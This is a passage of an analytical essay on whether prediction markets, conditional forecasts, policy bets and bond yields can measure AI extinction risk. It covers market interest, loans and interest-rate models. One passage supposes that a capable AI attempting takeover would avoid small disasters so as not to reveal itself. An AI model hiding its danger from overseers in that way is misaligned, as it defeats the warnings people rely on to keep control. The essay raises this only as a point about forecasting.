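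If a site paid exactly what its traders could earn elsewhere, the no-trade range would disappear. Kalshi pays 3.5% interest, so a trader who could earn 4% in a savings account gives up only half a percentage point a year. If she reinvests her interest in more NO shares, the highest price that can persist in a three-year market on an event with a 1% chance falls from 12 cents without interest to 2.4 cents. For a market running to 2100, it falls from 94 cents to about 30 cents.

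Many traders have better alternatives than a savings account. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* argued in 2024 that interest was unlikely to attract long-term forecasts, because over ten years a trader would still need an edge of about 20% to match traditional investments. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% per trade earns more than 10% in five trades, so bank interest doesn't compensate her for tying up her money in one long-term position. Antweiler's proposal goes further than Kalshi's scheme by having the site invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio suited to their tolerance for risk.

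Both sites pay interest on the current value of a position rather than on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, someone buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25, so she earns interest on $250 instead of $500. The difference matters less to a sceptic on an extinction market, whose NO shares keep most of their value unless the YES price rises a long way. Paying interest on current value could also invite manipulation. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a January 2026 essay by a Manifold user, describes a hypothetical trader who buys up an obscure market from 1% to 99% a minute before the site calculates interest, and then sells. Polymarket makes this harder by checking positions at a random moment each hour.

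There is little evidence yet on how well interest works in practice. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the two sites differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to interest alone. They also warn that Polymarket's policy of paying on only some markets could backfire. A trader who holds both YES and NO in a qualifying market earns 4% with almost no risk, and may then demand a higher return from every market that doesn't qualify.

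Polymarket has another way to free up capital when a question has several possible answers and only one can be right. Someone who holds NO on three candidates for the same office is sure to win at least two of those bets, so the site lets her convert them into two dollars in cash plus YES shares in the remaining candidates. This brings each NO price closer to a dollar. But it wouldn't help much if an extinction market were split into separate years. A sceptic with NO on 2027, 2028 and 2029 would have one dollar locked up instead of three, but the three YES prices could still add up to the same 11 or 12 cents.

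### Manifold's loans

Manifold instead lent traders their stakes back without interest. In January 2026, users recalled that the loans were mainly meant to encourage long-term bets. Manifold stopped the loans after April 30, 2024, as it prepared to introduce cash prizes, but had restored them by January 2026. By then it had cut the daily loan from 1.5% to 1%, and it had once lent 4%, according to *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) and the comments below it.

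At the 1% setting, the site each day lends a trader 1% of the stake she still has locked up. She gets back about 7% of her original stake in the first week, half in ten weeks, and 97% in a year. She repays the loan when the market resolves, whether she has won or lost.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest would work better than loans. It considers a fair coin flip that resolves in a week and a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day. Staking 100 mana costs her the equivalent of 6.8 mana without a loan, 6.6 with one, and only 0.07 if the site pays 1% interest a day. Even with faster loans, a fair bet remains slightly unattractive unless the site returns the whole stake at once, because she pays before she gets her money back.

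That argument is correct, but a one-week bet shows loans at their weakest, and interest of 1% a day is extraordinarily generous. Loans help most when the wait is much longer than the few months that it takes to return the stake. The table gives the highest price that can stand on a 1% event three years away:

| Return that traders can earn elsewhere | No repair | 3.5% interest on positions | Loans of 1% a day |
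|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 12 cents | 2.4 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 10% a year | 26 cents | 18 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 20% a year | 43 cents | 36 cents | 8.5 cents |

This supports part of another Manifold user's reply. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) accepts that interest is mostly the better answer to the time value of money, but argues that it doesn't make up for the profit a good bettor could make on other questions. A loan lets her bet on those questions too. Loans also let people keep betting when they have run out of mana, a benefit unrelated to long waits. A commenter added that interest would cost Manifold enormous amounts of mana, while loans cost it mana only when an account occasionally ends up below zero. A real-money site would have to cover those accounts in dollars.

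The same commenter doubted that either scheme addresses the main obstacle. He thought most users are not very sensitive to small differences in expected value. In his view, they avoid long-term questions because feedback takes years and they can't be sure Manifold will still exist in 2029.

Manifold's loans were running in 2023, when the 2030 market stood at about 25%. If every trader had put the probability at 1% and received loans of 1% a day, the price could have stayed that high only if traders expected to make nearly 30% a year on other bets. Some good traders may have expected that. If traders did not, lock-up explains little of the 25%, and the rest must come from the enthusiasm of YES buyers or real worry about AI.

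### Why the repairs don't help someone who expects extinction

A trader who expects the world to end before she has to repay a loan can use Manifold's loans to bet in long-term markets on other subjects. She would otherwise have no reason to lock up mana in a question about an election in 2032, but the loans return nearly all of it within a year, so she can use it on questions that resolve sooner.

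In the extinction market itself, though, a loan only returns the stake of a trader who bets on extinction, and her winnings are still worthless to her. She does receive interest earlier, but at 3.5% a year, a 5-cent share earns about half a cent over three years.

Interest and loans mostly benefit NO buyers, who put up most of the money. Among traders with no use for money after extinction, 3.5% interest would lower the highest price that can last for three years from 11 cents to about 1.4. The lower price would be more accurate if they all thought extinction nearly impossible, but even further below their estimate if they all thought it 30% likely.

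## Conditional markets, proxy questions and bond prices as substitutes

Since no contract can pay a trader after extinction, forum writers and economists have looked instead at markets on smaller disasters, new laws and other forecasters' opinions, and at government bond prices. Traders who are right about these will usually be alive to spend their winnings. But inferring extinction risk from these prices requires assumptions that the markets don't test.

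### Chains of conditional questions

A conditional market counts only if a stated condition holds; otherwise the site returns all stakes. A chain of conditional questions can split extinction into steps, some of which leave most people alive. Metaculus has a series like this on global catastrophes. Around the start of 2025, its forecasts were:

| Question | Forecast | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
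| Will the human population fall by at least 10% within five years, at some point this century? | 33% | 33% |
| If so, will AI be the main cause? | 40% | 13% |
| If AI is the cause, will the population fall by at least 95%? | 50% | 6.6% |

Extinction requires one more step, the death of the remaining 5%. Metaculus's separate forecast of a 2% chance that AI cuts the population below 5,000 is consistent with this chain if about three in ten catastrophes that kill 95% of people go on to kill nearly everyone else.

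If the same questions paid money instead of points, the first would work tolerably, since most people would survive a disaster that killed 10%. On the third, at most one YES holder in twenty would live to collect. A trader who thought YES was 50% likely should pay only about 5 cents for it, even if survivors could spend money as usual. With that price, the chain's product would be 0.7% instead of 6.6%. At the last step, a YES share would be worth nothing, as in any extinction market. So the chain would give usable prices for the early steps, but not for the ones that separate extinction from other disasters.

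Multiplying forecasts together also compounds the disagreement between forecasters. The middle half of Metaculus forecasters ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question, from 15% to 75% on the second, and from 15% to 87.5% on the third. A forecaster at the low end of all three ranges would get a product of 0.3%, and one at the high end would get 34%.

Conditional prices are also easy to mistake for advice. Metaculus forecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe at 50% if general AI arrives between 2025 and 2030, but at 12% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. These forecasts show only that late arrival and safety tend to go together, perhaps because both are more likely in a world with cautious governments. A delay might remove most of the danger, but the forecasts don't show that it would.

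The error can even reverse the sign of a policy's apparent effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and the risk of extinction is 20% if it is and 2% if it isn't. Congress passes a moratorium with 60% probability if AI is dangerous, because the warning signs are visible, and with 10% probability if it isn't. The moratorium has no effect on the risk. The correct conditional prices are then 17% for extinction if the moratorium passes and 7.5% if it fails, so a law that does nothing appears to more than double the risk. The two prices would measure the law's effect only if something unrelated to the danger, such as a lottery, decided whether it passed.

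### Disasters that leave survivors

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which are shelters from a disaster. A ticket is valuable during the disaster, so its holder doesn't need a working bank afterwards. Its price depends on the chance of the disaster, how much the shelter improves the holder's odds of survival, and how much she values surviving. If she values her survival at $10 million, a ticket is worth $30,000 when the chance of disaster is 1% and the shelter improves her odds by 30 percentage points. It is also worth $30,000 when the chance is 10% and the shelter improves her odds by 3 points. A ticket would be nearly worthless against an AI that could find and kill people in shelters, however likely the attack was.

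*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that markets on existential risk correct only one of two errors. People who overestimate the risk gradually lose money, but people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The essay suggests betting instead on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events are survivable and recur, so traders who are too relaxed lose money as often as those who are too worried.

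This is a good way to price near misses. Estimating extinction risk from them also requires knowing what fraction of such incidents would be fatal to humanity. If traders expect 20 serious losses of control over AI systems a year and one in 1,000 would be fatal, the annual risk is 2%. If one in 100,000 would be, the risk is 0.02%. Trading can improve the estimate of how many incidents will occur, but nobody has ever observed a fatal one from which to estimate the fraction.

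Markets on death tolls are an attempt to estimate the risk of very large disasters by extrapolating from smaller ones. In many kinds of disaster, including plagues and wars, frequency falls along a fairly regular curve as the size of the event increases. One Manifold user hoped to trace the curve for AI by opening a series of markets on AI disasters before 2029, with a separate question for each death toll. Early on, traders put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 at 55%, although the higher toll cannot be more likely than the lower one. Most of these markets had fewer than 15 traders.

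Better prices would not make it reliable to extrapolate from smaller disasters to extinction. Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion before 2032, and a 25% chance of one that kills at least 1,000 or costs at least $200 billion. Ignoring the dollar thresholds, a disaster ten times as large is about 31% as likely. If that ratio held up to eight billion deaths, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 12,000. Changing the second forecast from 25% to 35% would raise that chance to about 1 in 860.

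AI disasters may also not follow such a curve. People who expect a sudden takeoff think that AI might kill a few people in car accidents and later kill everyone at once, with no mid-sized disasters in between. The creator of the Manifold series thinks the arguments for this are too speculative to justify abandoning the pattern of other disasters. That pattern is a reasonable starting point for AI accidents. But a capable AI trying to take over, unlike a plague or an earthquake, would have reason to avoid small disasters that might give it away. Low prices on small disasters should therefore reassure only someone who already expects trouble to build up gradually. High prices are also ambiguous, because a disaster that kills thousands might frighten governments into preventing a larger one.

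### Bets on protective policy

A pessimist could also bet that governments will act. Proposed bets include a US moratorium on new data centres, a federal AI safety law, and an agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI. If she thinks people are more likely to survive if such a policy passes, she would win the bet when she is more likely to be able to use the money.

Suppose a trader puts the chance of a moratorium at 10%, and her chance of survival at 80% if it passes and 40% if it doesn't. A YES share on the moratorium is then worth up to 18 cents to her, because she is twice as likely to be alive to spend the money if it passes. She can profit by trading with someone who has no opinion on AI risk and considers only whether the moratorium will pass.

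One reply is that money may be most useful if a moderate policy passes or a policy narrowly fails, because people might then survive with a lot of work still to pay for. If no policy comes close to passing, the pessimist expects to die, and if an excellent one passes, AI may make everyone so rich that money hardly matters. This would make it hard for her to tell which side of the bet to take. Her stake also gives others a reason to oppose the moratorium, and she can't spend it campaigning for one while it is locked up.

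If many traders reason as she does, the price also becomes a worse guide to whether the moratorium will pass, because the market will show 18% when they all consider it 10% likely. The price doesn't become a guide to extinction risk either. An observer could work out from it that traders value money twice as highly if the moratorium passes, but only by already knowing that its true chance was 10%.

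Bets on what AI companies will do can resolve much sooner. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic, a leading AI developer, pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). At 4% annual interest, tying up money for three weeks costs about a quarter of a cent per dollar, and winners could expect to be alive to collect. If the rules made clear what counted as a pause, that price was far easier to read as a probability than any extinction price. But it is hard to infer the level of risk from it, because a company might pause after finding something alarming or because it had become more careful.

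### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Another approach is to pay forecasters before anyone knows the answer. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues developed, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of another group working on the same question. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen extended the idea to a self-resolving market. Traders forecast in turn, and the market may close at random after each forecast. When it closes, the site uses the last forecast in place of the outcome to pay nearly all the earlier traders. Payment can arrive within days, so neither extinction nor a long wait reduces its value.

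The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and adds what she knows, so if everyone is honest, her forecast is the best informed. An earlier trader who expects the others to be honest can't predict which way their extra information will move the price, so her own estimate is her best guess at the last forecast.

This ties the price to the evidence traders hold, and only as long as they expect each other to report it. A trader who believes the risk is 40%, but expects everyone after her to say 5%, earns most by saying 5%. On a question about a company's sales, somebody may have seen the accounts, and her reports can make the others' forecasts more accurate. Nobody has comparable evidence on extinction, so traders could keep reporting a familiar round number simply because they expect each other to, and none of them would be penalized if it were wrong.

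Yudkowsky opened a cruder version on Manifold. The question is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the site will cancel the market in 2027 and return all stakes. Until then, traders who buy low and sell high can use the profit on other bets, so they are betting on what other users will come to think. Around the start of 2025, the market was at 13%, while the ordinary 2030 market was at 5%. Part of the gap may come from the penalty that ordinary extinction markets impose on YES buyers. But Yudkowsky's market probably also attracts people who share his views, and we can't tell from the two prices how much of the gap that explains.

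### Why extinction and rapid growth could both raise interest rates

Bonds are the only substitute with a market large enough to rule out thin trading. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether it goes well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. People who fear extinction affect the rate by spending their money beforehand, so nobody needs to collect a payout afterwards.

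The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected consumption growth. The term ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death, and σ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people come to expect a 5% yearly chance of extinction, ρ rises to about 6% and the rate to about 8%.

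Chow and colleagues then allow for uncertainty about when AI arrives. In their main case, its arrival has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | +3 points |
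| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

Even if the model is right, the 30-year interest rate is a poor measure of extinction risk in particular. When Chow and colleagues changed the share of AI arrivals that cause extinction from none to all, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A very high rate would suggest that investors expected transformative AI, but it would hardly show whether they expected rapid growth or extinction. Share prices don't reliably distinguish the two either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that fear of extinction lowers share prices, while rapid growth could raise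 them through higher profits or lower them through higher interest rates.

The evidence is also much better for growth than for extinction. The 2023 paper finds that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and a survey of forecasters covering 89 countries. For extinction, Chow and colleagues have to rely mostly on how individuals respond to the prospect of an early death. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. That supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it doesn't show that a whole economy's interest rate would respond.

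### Objections to the interest-rate argument

A few thousand worried people can't move the rate, because it depends on everyone who saves or borrows. Even the worried may change their behaviour only slightly. The borrower in the earlier example, who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a year, should borrow only about 5% of her income. She may also reason that her savings will matter only if people survive, and plan for that case. Professional investors could bet on higher rates, but a sudden takeoff would leave them no time to profit. A related worry is that AI's gains will go to a small elite. Chow and colleagues reply that richer investors have more influence on prices, but this helps here only if the rich are among those who expect AI to transform the economy.

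Other fears about AI push the rate down. People who expect to lose their jobs or live through a crash have good reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues accept that disasters short of extinction may lower real rates for this reason. If half of savers feared extinction and half feared unemployment, the two effects might offset each other and leave the interest rate close to normal.

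Growth may not raise interest rates as the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people get more of the same goods, an extra dollar becomes less useful as they get richer. But if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar may be worth about as much in the future as it is now, and people will still want to save.

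### What bond yields did when new models came out

The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simplest version of the interest-rate argument, news of faster AI progress should have raised yields. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

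Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with those around 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. The changes were statistically significant over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but not over 30 days on either side. The researchers then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and for those it was significant over both periods. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

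In a simple model, the average release either lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That is hard to reconcile with a real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

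Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone shouldn't alter the ratio between their prices. But the ratio did change around releases for maturities of nine years and more, so falling fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several others:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy bonds expect to earn less, which makes safe savings more attractive to them.
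- The gains may go to wealthy households, who save much of what they receive.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, though, which counts against this.

Their data don't show which of these accounts is right. But if either of the first two is, investors could expect rapid growth from AI and still push rates down. Low rates would then be poor evidence that transformative AI is far away, and Chow and colleagues' conclusion would lose its main support. The study does suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, although thirty events in three years is a small sample.

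### Where long real rates stand

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Real rates then rose. On August 20, the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, up from 2.473% in February. That was the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The yield on ordinary 30-year bonds, which includes expected inflation, climbed further and passed 5.61% on September 29, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026).

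The real rate was about 1.4 points higher in August 2026 than at the end of 2022. Applied directly to this rise, Chow and colleagues' model would imply that investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it roughly a one-in-four chance by 2043. However, Tipswatch attributes the rise during 2026 mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavy government and corporate borrowing. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) also links September's jump in yields to inflation fears and a strong economic report.

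AI may still have contributed to higher interest rates through ordinary borrowing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. Companies that borrow for data centres compete with other borrowers and push rates up, whatever lenders believe about takeoff or extinction. The firms are betting that their profits will grow to match the spending, which requires their customers to survive.
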